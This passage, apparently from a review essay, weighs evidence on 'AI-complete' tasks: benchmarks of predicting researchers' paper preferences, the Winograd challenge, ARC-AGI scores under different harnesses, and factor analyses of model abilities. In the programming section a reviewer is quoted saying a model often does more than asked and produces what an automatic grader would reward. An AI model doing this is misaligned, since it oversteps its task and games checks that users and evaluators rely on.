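| Gemini 3 Flash, page images | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| PaperScorer, text | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| PaperScorer, page images | 68.3% | 77.5% |

The simple features include the length of the paper and of its sentences, and the number of references to figures. Paper length was the strongest predictor on both sets, and longer papers were more likely to be accepted. On ICLR, the best model beat this regression by only about seven percentage points, and it is hard to know how much of that gain came from understanding the research.

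Other results suggest that much of this accuracy didn't come from following the papers' technical arguments. When Konan and colleagues shrank all the pages of a paper into a single image, accuracy on ICLR fell only from 68.3% to 66.1%, although the underlying model could then read about 30% of the text instead of 80%. Models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 14 billion parameters did about equally well. If the task mainly required following a technical argument, we would expect larger models and legible text to help much more.

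The model was accurate on papers that reviewers rated very high or very low, but every system was close to chance on papers with middling ratings, where a reader would most like a second opinion.

PaperScorer's confidence scores did at least indicate which of its predictions to trust, as Ought had wanted. After a standard correction, they closely matched its accuracy. It was at least 70% confident about roughly a third of the ICLR papers, and nearly 80% of those predictions were right. In real use, where conferences reject most submissions, its predictions of rejection would be right 82% of the time and its predictions of acceptance only 47%.

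Hoepner and colleagues tried a finer prediction, which of two papers would get the higher review score or more citations per month. They trained a small neural network on titles and abstracts. The table shows how often it picked the right paper.

| Source of the papers | Review scores | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 59% | 65% |
| NeurIPS | 58% | 60% |
| All venues on the review site OpenReview | 51% | 61% |

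The network could not predict review scores when it had to compare papers from different venues. Conferences use different standards, so a score of 6 at one may mean something else at another. Citations are counted the same way everywhere, which makes them easier to predict. On a separate collection of language-processing papers, the network picked the more cited paper 67% of the time.

Citations are a poor substitute for preference, however, and one can predict them without reading the paper. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether each of 10,386 new papers had an author on a list of established researchers. Papers with such an author were twice as likely to be in the top tenth for early citations. Some of this may be because established researchers do better work, but they also attract citations because they are well known.

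*TastyBench*, an early research update, used how quickly papers gain citations as a measure of "research taste", the ability to choose good projects. Leading language models predicted this rate badly from summaries, but the developers suspected that the measure was flawed.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a judge trained directly on citations, which provide plenty of examples, in this case 700,000 pairs of papers. Fan and colleagues tried this judge as the shared starting point for predicting the choices of their seven quantum researchers. After the same personal adjustments, it scored 0.644, compared with 0.693 for their own starting point. Learning what gets cited therefore helped somewhat to predict a researcher's choices, but less than learning to compare proposals on several criteria.

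### Experts' shared view of merit

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a benchmark, *TASTE*, to test whether AI models can judge research that has no results yet. It consists of pairs of proposals for AI safety research, which aims to understand and reduce the risks of AI systems. For each pair, a model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, such as why a defence that does well in tests fails against new attacks. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

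Before the discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of researchers outside the pair only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% for judgments that a researcher felt strongly about but did not improve for the rest.

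Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs on which one researcher was strongly confident and gave scores at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experts agree with the labels on these pairs 77% of the time. The figure is 83% in a stricter comparison that uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

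The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time. With so few pairs, a model guessing at random would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so this result is barely distinguishable from luck. All the other models scored within that range, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do much better than most on general tests of AI agents.

The models failed partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the question they were written for, although both they and the researchers had been told to ignore this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Guessing would get about half of those right, so it seems to have applied a consistent but mistaken standard. Removing the question from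 the prompt raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points.

Examples of researchers' past preferences helped some models but not others. In their written explanations, models given examples often relied on simple patterns, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like. Relying on such patterns would be a sensible start for predicting one person's taste, but it is a poor way to judge whether a proposal is good.

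Researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals (six minutes each), then 60 minutes to discuss them (four minutes each). A commenter on the forum post announcing *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. These are slow judgments by the 2018 project's definition, but a researcher deciding how to spend the next six months would take much longer. The 77% may therefore underestimate how far experts would agree if they had a day for each pair.

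### How much of the answer is luck

If reviewers disagree about the same paper, no system can predict all of their decisions. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently judge some of the same submissions. Konan and colleagues report that each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted. The figures they use from these experiments correspond to the following results per 1,000 papers.

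| | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 145 | 115 |
| Committee A rejects | 115 | 625 |

The committees agree on 770 of 1,000 papers, but rejecting every paper would match either committee's decisions on 740. Committee B accepts 56% of the papers that A accepts and rejects 84% of those that A rejects. On a test with equal numbers of papers that A accepted and rejected, like the one used for PaperScorer, B would therefore match A's decision about 70% of the time.

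PaperScorer got 68.3% on ICLR. The comparison is rough because ICLR is a different conference, but it suggests that a small model working mostly from a paper's general appearance predicts a committee's decision almost as well as another committee of experts would. Hoepner and colleagues found something similar for scores, using a network that saw only the title and abstract. On a sample of ICLR papers, the network reached a correlation of 0.33, compared with 0.41 between one reviewer's score and the average of the others'.

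Reviewers may still understand papers much better than such systems do. They may notice many things that the systems miss, but if each reviewer notices different things, their opinions won't predict each other well.

A system can also do better than 70%, because it doesn't have to reproduce the randomness in a second committee's decisions. Konan and colleagues assume that each paper has its own probability of acceptance. If that probability is 60%, the best prediction is "accept", which will be wrong 40% of the time. Averaging over all papers, they estimate that even a system that knew these probabilities exactly would be right about 80% of the time on a balanced test. They treat this estimate as a rough guide because it depends on one set of experiments and on an assumption about how the probabilities are distributed.

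PaperScorer's 77.5% on arXiv papers is close to that limit, but the arXiv test may be easier for reasons unrelated to merit. Authors uploaded many of the accepted papers after review, so these versions may include improvements the reviewers asked for. Papers that nobody submitted could also look less finished than reviewed ones.

For individual preferences, the limit on prediction accuracy depends on how often a person would make the same choice again. Suppose Alice has a stable preference between any two papers, but a tenth of the time she misreads something or is in a hurry and picks the other one. If her mistakes are independent, she will repeat her choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and a system that knew her preferences perfectly would predict 90% of her choices. A test should therefore ask each researcher to judge some pairs twice, because without a measure of their consistency,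 a score of 69% could be poor or close to the best possible.

Real changes of mind make this harder. Alice may love papers about a technique while she is using it and ignore them a year later. The standards of a whole field shift too. PaperScorer's accuracy fell sharply between 2025 and 2026, and models trained only on papers up to 2025 did poorly on papers from 2026. The users in *PaperFlow* also changed their interests, but according to a plan its developers had written.

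A capable colleague could cope with some of this drift, because they would hear that Alice had started a new project and expect her reading to change. Testing whether a system can do the same is fair if the system also receives that information. If it has only a record of what Alice liked last year, the test partly measures how predictable her career has been.

### Little to memorise, plenty to exploit

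The main argument for paper-preference prediction is that the answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, so a system can't look them up. A thousand researchers and ten thousand new papers make ten million possible ratings, almost none of which anyone has written down. By contrast, a system can look up the number of piano tuners in Chicago or find PolitiFact's article about a claim.

The limited evidence available supports this argument. Konan and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.5 remembered the decisions on their test papers, since some had become public before its training ended. It recognised many of the papers, but the decisions it reported recalling were no more accurate than chance after correcting for its tendency to answer "accept". It was also no more accurate on papers it recognised than on others. If models don't reliably remember published decisions, they are even less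 likely to remember private opinions. The proposals in *TASTE* were also new, which may be one reason that such knowledgeable models did so badly.

However, a system can take shortcuts without memorising anything. It can learn that long papers do well, that famous authors attract citations, or that most quantum researchers prefer the same proposals. If Alice works on proofs, it can predict, usually correctly, that she will prefer a paper full of proofs to one about image recognition. None of this requires understanding what either paper contributes. The original argument for calling the task AI-complete was that it requires understanding both the technical details and the person, but a system that understands little of either could reach current scores.

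Choosing better test questions would remove many of these shortcuts. If the two papers in a pair are on the same topic, are of similar length and have equally obscure authors, a system can't use topic, length or fame to predict which one a researcher will prefer. If two researchers disagree about a pair, general popularity doesn't help either, because a system that makes the same prediction for both people is right exactly half the time. To do better than half on such pairs, a system has to connect something about the paper with something about the person.

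Even then, a low score would be weak evidence that a system lacks general ability. Most intelligent people would also fail to guess which of two quantum algorithms a specialist finds more useful, and experts in AI safety matched each other's first impressions only 53% of the time. A consistently high score on same-topic pairs that divide researchers would be much more impressive, because it would show that a system can read new technical work and anticipate how a particular person will see it. It would not show whether the system could do the research itself.

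Such a test would take a lot of researchers' time. Measuring accuracy to within three percentage points requires about a thousand judgments. If each researcher disagreed with a colleague on a third of the pairs they both judged, finding a thousand judgments on which they differed would take about three thousand in total. That would require 120 researchers making 25 choices each, as the seven in the quantum study did. Repeating some pairs to check consistency would require more judgments, and the researchers would have to read each paper carefully enough for their answers to be meaningful.

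## The historical record: tasks once called AI-complete

Paper-preference prediction is too new to have much record, but other tasks were called AI-complete decades ago, and machines now do many of them well. The necessity claim is that doing such a task in full requires general intelligence, and whether these successes support it depends on the kind of machine that succeeded. If a program that does nothing else matches people at a task, the task as posed did not require general intelligence. If only broad language models match people, that supports the claim, but weakly, because developers may have stopped building narrow systems once the broad ones were good enough.

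In 2012 Yampolskiy listed 15 candidates for AI-complete tasks, mostly from other people's writing. They include vision, machine translation, dreaming, foreign policy and "change management for biomedical ontologies", which means keeping formal vocabularies of medicine up to date. There is no agreed test of whether a program handles foreign policy as well as a diplomat. A history of solved tasks therefore over-represents those that somebody turned into a test with right answers, which are also the easiest for a narrow system to learn. This bias probably makes the label "AI-complete" look wrong more often than it was.

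Each system in this table did one thing only, and did it about as well as some relevant group of people.

| Task | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open question answering | IBM's Watson, 2011 | Beat two champions at Jeopardy |
| Image understanding | Microsoft's ResNet, 2015 | 3.6% errors in naming objects in photographs, against about 5% for a practised person |
| Machine translation | Microsoft's Chinese–English system, 2018 | Judges rated its news sentences level with professional translations |
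| Pronoun puzzles | RoBERTa, retrained on similar puzzles, 2019 | 90.1% correct, where people get nearly all |
| Programming | DeepMind's AlphaCode, 2022 | Placed near the middle of the field in online contests |

### Translation, images and questions

The argument that translation needs general knowledge is older than the term "AI-complete". In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no program could reliably translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. To work out that "pen" meant a playpen, the program would have to know the usual sizes of boxes, playpens and writing pens, and it would need similar knowledge about everything else to translate other text. Half a century later, Yampolskiy listed translation as a candidate AI-complete task, citing only Wikipedia.

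Whether the 2018 system refuted Bar-Hillel depends on whether translation means translating single sentences or whole documents. Microsoft's judges looked at one sentence at a time. When Samuel Läubli and colleagues had professional translators compare whole documents, the translators preferred the human versions. Translating news sentences therefore didn't require general intelligence, since a narrow system had learned to do it, but that system couldn't translate articles as well as a professional. General language models have since taken over much of the work, but the organisers of the field's main annual contest subtitled their 2024 report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet".

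This difficulty is worse for image understanding. The Jargon File's standard was seeing as well as a human, whereas ResNet chose from a list of 1,000 categories and could make five guesses per photograph. It could identify a dog in a picture but couldn't explain why the people around it were laughing.

Broad models come much closer to what the Jargon File described. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. The model had to read text, recognise places and follow plans over a long game, so the result is evidence of much more than vision, and it is hard to say how much it shows about vision itself.

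For question answering, Yampolskiy anticipated the problem by excluding standalone questions, such as Jeopardy clues. General language models were the first systems that could handle a long series of connected questions, and they still lead. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, places Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second both in factual knowledge and on HLE-Diamond, a set of hard questions that test reasoning as well as knowledge. GPT-6.2 Astra leads the firm's tests of scientific research work and of building interactive 3D scenes.

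We would expect this if answering any question required general intelligence, but also if companies preferred to sell one product that does everything. Nobody has spent a similar amount on a system that only answers questions, so there is no narrow system to compare against.

### The Winograd schema challenge

The pronoun puzzles are the best-documented case, because people who helped design the test later wrote about how AI systems beat it. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2010 as a better measure of understanding than the Turing test. Language understanding was already called AI-complete, and the puzzles were meant to be a small, easily scored sample of it.

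Levesque's standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." "It" means the trophy, but if "large" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. A reader seems to need to know how containers work to get both right. Other puzzles draw on knowledge of physics, manners or the cost of college.

The pairs also block simple tricks. A program that always picks the most recent noun, or follows any other rule that ignores the changed word, gets exactly one sentence of each pair right. The test used one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so such a program would score 50% on average. The designers also rejected puzzles that a program could solve from word associations. They would not use "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

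At a 2016 contest, no system did much better than chance. The first system to beat chance scored 57.1% in 2018, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Kocijan's system reached 72.5% in May 2019, and another team's reached 90.1% six months later. That team started with RoBERTa, a language model that had learned to fill in missing words in ordinary text, and trained it further on tens of thousands of similar puzzles.

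RoBERTa was trained on a wide range of text, but the system built from it could only choose between two answers. In 2020 GPT-3, a much broader model, got about 88% with no extra training, although some of the puzzles had been in its training text. It still could not reliably multiply two-digit numbers. So neither model had general intelligence, which means a high score on these puzzles did not require it.

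Several people had predicted this. In February 2011, Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" but no progress on understanding. Ed Hovy said a smart graduate student could probably solve the challenge, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the 2019 system. Kocijan and colleagues now agree that solving the puzzles is no substitute for common sense, "let alone for intelligence".

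Hofstadter was right about the test, since passing it was poor evidence that the 2019 systems were intelligent. But he expected tricks that would work only on pronouns, and most of the improvement came instead from learning to predict ordinary text, which has turned out to be useful for translation, programming and much else. The 2019 results were an early sign of a method that would lead to far more general systems.

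The test also covered only a small part of the open-ended ability it was meant to sample. Davis wrote most of the puzzles, at about three an hour, and the standard collection was a fixed set of 285 sentences that had been online for years.

### Programming

The task that Yampolskiy classed as AI-hard includes working out what the customer leaves unstated. AlphaCode did not have to do this, because contest problems specify exactly what the program must do and include sample inputs with the correct outputs. AlphaCode generated up to a million programs per problem, discarded those that failed the samples, and submitted at most ten of the rest. Neither a human contestant nor a programmer whose customer has only a vague idea of what to build could work this way.

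General models now do far more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents one model as the best available at software engineering, web browsing and science. But unstated requirements are still a weakness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the next version solves extremely hard problems, but that "what did the user want me to do" is also extremely hard for it. He adds that it often does more than asked and seems good at producing what an automatic grader would reward. This is one reviewer's judgment, though he says most users' reactions were also negative.

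Of the five tasks, programming in Yampolskiy's full sense therefore still has the strongest claim to being AI-complete. No narrow system has come close to doing it, and a leading general model does badly at the part that seems to need the most general understanding.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to avoid the faults of earlier tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only elementary ideas such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so neither knowledge nor memorised answers should help.

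The test remained hard for AI systems for about five years. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5%, and OpenAI's reasoning models then did well too. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a harder version in March 2025. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the old puzzles and 3% on the new ones.

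By December 2025, a startup using GPT-5.2 had reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) that a year later the contest winner scored 91.25% on the private puzzles.

The foundation believes that some of this progress came from training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. As evidence, the foundation quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3, which referred to the number 3 as green. ARC-AGI represents 3 as green, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention colours or the test.

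Narrow systems provide stronger evidence about what the puzzles require:

- Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It also solved 7% of ARC-AGI-2.
- Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles with a program that contains no neural network at all.
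- Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

None of these systems can hold a conversation, yet the last one scored more than ten times as high as o3 did in 2025. At least a third of the puzzles therefore don't require general intelligence. The narrow systems still score far below the leaders, so their results don't show whether the harder puzzles do.

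### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. They score higher if they use fewer actions. People solved every game in the foundation's tests, while frontier models scored below 1%.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's first explanation, based on 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In July, OpenAI found another cause. The official test software discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to interpret the game again each time. When the record grew too long, the software also deleted the oldest moves. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI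 let it keep its reasoning and summarise old material.

The foundation now reports two scores. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, it can use the memory features its developer built.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
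| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different setups. It adds that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", well above its best result in the standard setup. But the change of setup doesn't explain the whole gap, since the best OpenAI score in the standard setup rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

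Both setups are defensible. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a test that erases a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that human players don't have. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that the standard setup provides all the information a player needs, and that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with its own notes. Anyone who calls the test "solved" should therefore say which setup they mean.

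The human standard is just as unclear. Every game was solvable by somebody, but OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would have scored 48%. On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person who finished the level. By this measure it is well above the typical human player, which is a higher bar than many people mean by "human-level".

The high scores have all come from systems that contain a broad language model, even among the small offline systems in the 2026 contest. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on a single graphics card with an open language model that tests guesses about each game and records the confirmed rules in files. He attributes the result to many separate engineering choices. This pattern of high scores is the weaker kind of evidence for the necessity claim, because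 a network trained only on such games might yet do as well, as happened with part of ARC-AGI-2.

### Moved goalposts or unforeseen routes

One explanation for this history is the AI effect, in which people redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. As a result, Shapiro writes, the field "is left with only its failures". Shapiro gives the example of SAINT, James Slagle's program for solving calculus problems at the level of a first-year student. It counted as AI research when Slagle wrote it, but many people no longer think of such programs as AI now that commercial software does much more.

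The other explanation is that the tests had faults, and machines passed them in ways their designers had not foreseen. Test designers usually reason from what a person would need to succeed. That can mislead them, because *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports findings that the puzzles people find hard are not the ones AI systems find hard. Designers also look for tasks that current systems fail. The foundation's report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), says that every version of ARC aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". Low scores at launch are therefore intended, and are little evidence of whether the task needs general intelligence.

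The timing of the objections helps to tell these explanations apart. If critics accept a test until a machine passes it and only then find fault, they are probably moving the goalposts. Hofstadter objected to the Winograd challenge eight years before a machine passed it, so that charge doesn't apply to him. ARC Prize likewise says it made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, but it wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people.

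A better check is to list in advance what else a system that passes the test should be able to do, then see whether it can do those things. If it can and critics still dismiss the result, the AI effect is the more likely explanation. If it can't, the test was at fault. SAINT fails this check because it could only do calculus. People who stopped seeing it as a step towards general intelligence were right, even if it was unfair to stop calling it AI. RoBERTa fails for much the same reason.

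ARC-AGI-3 is harder to judge. GPT-6 Astra can clearly do more than one kind of task, and the foundation calls it meaningful progress towards generalisation. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, also calls the model impressive, but says the key question is how robust its abilities are, and expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The foundation concedes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life mostly lacks. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can come up with new ideas. The launch paper for ARC-AGI-3 had already described the gap between machines and people as "definitionally a moving target", so a new test does not necessarily mean the foundation is moving the goalposts.

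ARC-AGI-3 was built partly to test whether a system can work out a goal that nobody has stated. GPT-6.2 Astra did this in every game in the adapted setup, but Mowshowitz found it bad at working out what its users wanted. If more careful tests confirm his impression, skill at guessing a game's goal doesn't carry over to guessing a person's, and the perfect score shows less than the designers hoped.

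## Statistical evidence: whether ability on one task goes with ability on others

If a task is AI-complete, a system that can do it in full can also do everything else. Nobody has a system that does everything, so researchers can only test the weaker prediction that imperfect systems that do better on the task should also do better on nearly everything else. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Their main tool, factor analysis, also works on AI models' benchmark scores.

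### A general factor in four invented models

Suppose four models take three tests and get these percentages:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Reading charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly in step, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together. Maths has a correlation of 0.8 with each of the other tests, while coding and charts have a correlation of 0.4 with each other.

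Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, puts the tests on a common scale and finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. The weights here are 0.64 for maths and 0.54 for each of the others, so the sum is nearly a plain average. It captures 78% of the variance, compared with a third if the three tests were unrelated. Researchers call such a component a general factor if it accounts for much of the variance and every test contributes to it positively. The next component, the coding score minus the chart score, captures another 20%. It mainly separates C, which is much better at charts than at coding, from B and D.

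Factor analysis proper first excludes the part of each score that is unrelated to the other tests, including luck. Its percentages sometimes refer only to the variance that the tests share, so they aren't always directly comparable with percentages of total variance.

If every pair of *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first principal component captures (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k* of the variance. For twelve tests with correlations of 0.79, that is 81%. So a high percentage is mostly another way of saying that scores rise together.

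### What researchers found in real models

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, with a mean correlation of 0.56 between tasks, but one factor wasn't enough to explain the scores. The researchers settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting text, and concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic". Their statistical model fitted the data rather badly, as one might expect with so few language models, but a second method produced much the same three factors.

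*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) used a far larger sample and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in human studies. Some of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Three of the twelve were collections of knowledge questions from the same source, with correlations of 0.98 or more between them, and none of the twelve tested spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac also left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or just accumulated knowledge, so they named it "artificial general ability".

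*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found a similarly dominant component, as did *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026). The most recent study, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), is also one of the most careful. It fixed its hypotheses in advance and used a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, with complete scores for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting.

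| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% for three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% for one factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% for one component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% for one factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% for one component |
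| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% for one component |

The number of factors depends partly on the rule a researcher uses to decide when to stop adding them. Zhu mentions another team that found eight factors, using 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The tendency of scores to rise together depends much less on such choices.

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened since companies began building specialised reasoning models. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. Zhu's figure of 79%, from a larger and later sample but different benchmarks, doesn't suggest that the factor has collapsed.

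The lowest figure comes from *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, in which the first component captures only about half the variance. This may be because the benchmarks are unusually varied, including video games, computer use and advanced mathematics. A much weaker second component gives high scores to models that are good at computer tasks but bad at vision and hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

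### Why a general factor doesn't make any task AI-complete

All these studies compare broad language models with each other. Adding a narrow fifth program to the invented table, one that scores 100 on coding and 0 on everything else, lowers the correlation between maths and coding from 0.8 to −0.1. So a high correlation among general models doesn't show that a task requires general ability, because the sample may leave out a narrow system that does the task well.

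WinoGrande, one of Ilić and Gignac's tests, is a large set of puzzles modelled on the Winograd schemas, such as the one about the trophy and the suitcase. Its average correlation with the other eleven tests was 0.77, slightly above the average for all pairs. Judged by these correlations, it is an excellent measure of general ability, yet a narrow system had already solved most of the original Winograd schemas in 2019.

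Scores can also rise together because they have a common cause. Among schoolchildren, shoe size is correlated with vocabulary because both increase with age. For language models, the obvious candidates for a common cause are model size and the amount of training. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models, the computing power used in training accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the first component.

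Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined scores on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. One factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and it was largely a proxy for model size, measured by number of parameters. After Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, so Zhu used release date instead. Date explained about half the variation in the leading factor, and adjusting for it cut that factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. In Krakauer's data, the same kind of adjustment cut the first component's share of variance from 90% to 77%.

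If newer and larger models do better because they have more of some general ability, controlling for date or size removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. Even after these corrections, models that score higher on one task tend to score higher on others.

Developers' choices are harder to correct for. Companies train for the benchmarks they know their customers and rivals watch. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar tables of scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs success at unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do it all because customers want models that can do many things. A task could be AI-complete in practice only in something like the deep world.

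Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding and computer tasks did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is weak, as Epoch AI says, because the second component was only borderline statistically significant. Most of the models involved are also now old.

Unequal preparation can hide a common ability as well as create the appearance of one. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models at first ranked quite differently on two sets of mathematics problems. The rankings became much more alike after every model was given some extra training to familiarise it with the tasks. Some of the apparent specialisation between models may therefore come from differences in practice.

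Zhu also tested more directly whether one number is enough, by hiding the scores on one benchmark and predicting them from the other eleven, using either a single general factor or three factors. Using three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, on a scale where always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. The improvement is small and disappeared when Zhu used a different type of prediction method, but it suggests that a general index leaves out something real about what models can do.

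### Weaknesses that all the models share

Factor analysis compares each model with the average model, so it can't detect a weakness that every model has. Subtracting 20 points from every chart score in the invented table would leave all the correlations unchanged. So would dividing every score in the table by ten, even though every model would then do badly on every task. A general factor shows that some models are better than others across tasks, but all of them could still be far below human level on some tasks.

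*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for such weaknesses by testing 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 families of four similar ones, and each model answered every question six times.

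The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers out of 16. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%.

GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got all 16 answers right for only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so for 92.4%, because nearly all its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Repeating a question to this model will therefore rarely change the result, but changing the question slightly might. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but had little trouble with the other three.

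An AI judge attributed about 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with symbolic ones. When Kelly and colleagues turned down the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, one of Google's models, its consistency score fell by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (2026), another set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in AI models.

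The results of *Humanity's First Exam* contain a strong general factor. Ranking the 18 models by consistency on mathematical tasks gives nearly the same order as ranking them by consistency on vision tasks, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. But all 18 scored lower on vision than on mathematics. A model's mathematics score is therefore a good guide to how its vision compares with that of other models, but a poor guide to whether it can do a visual task such as counting mugs.

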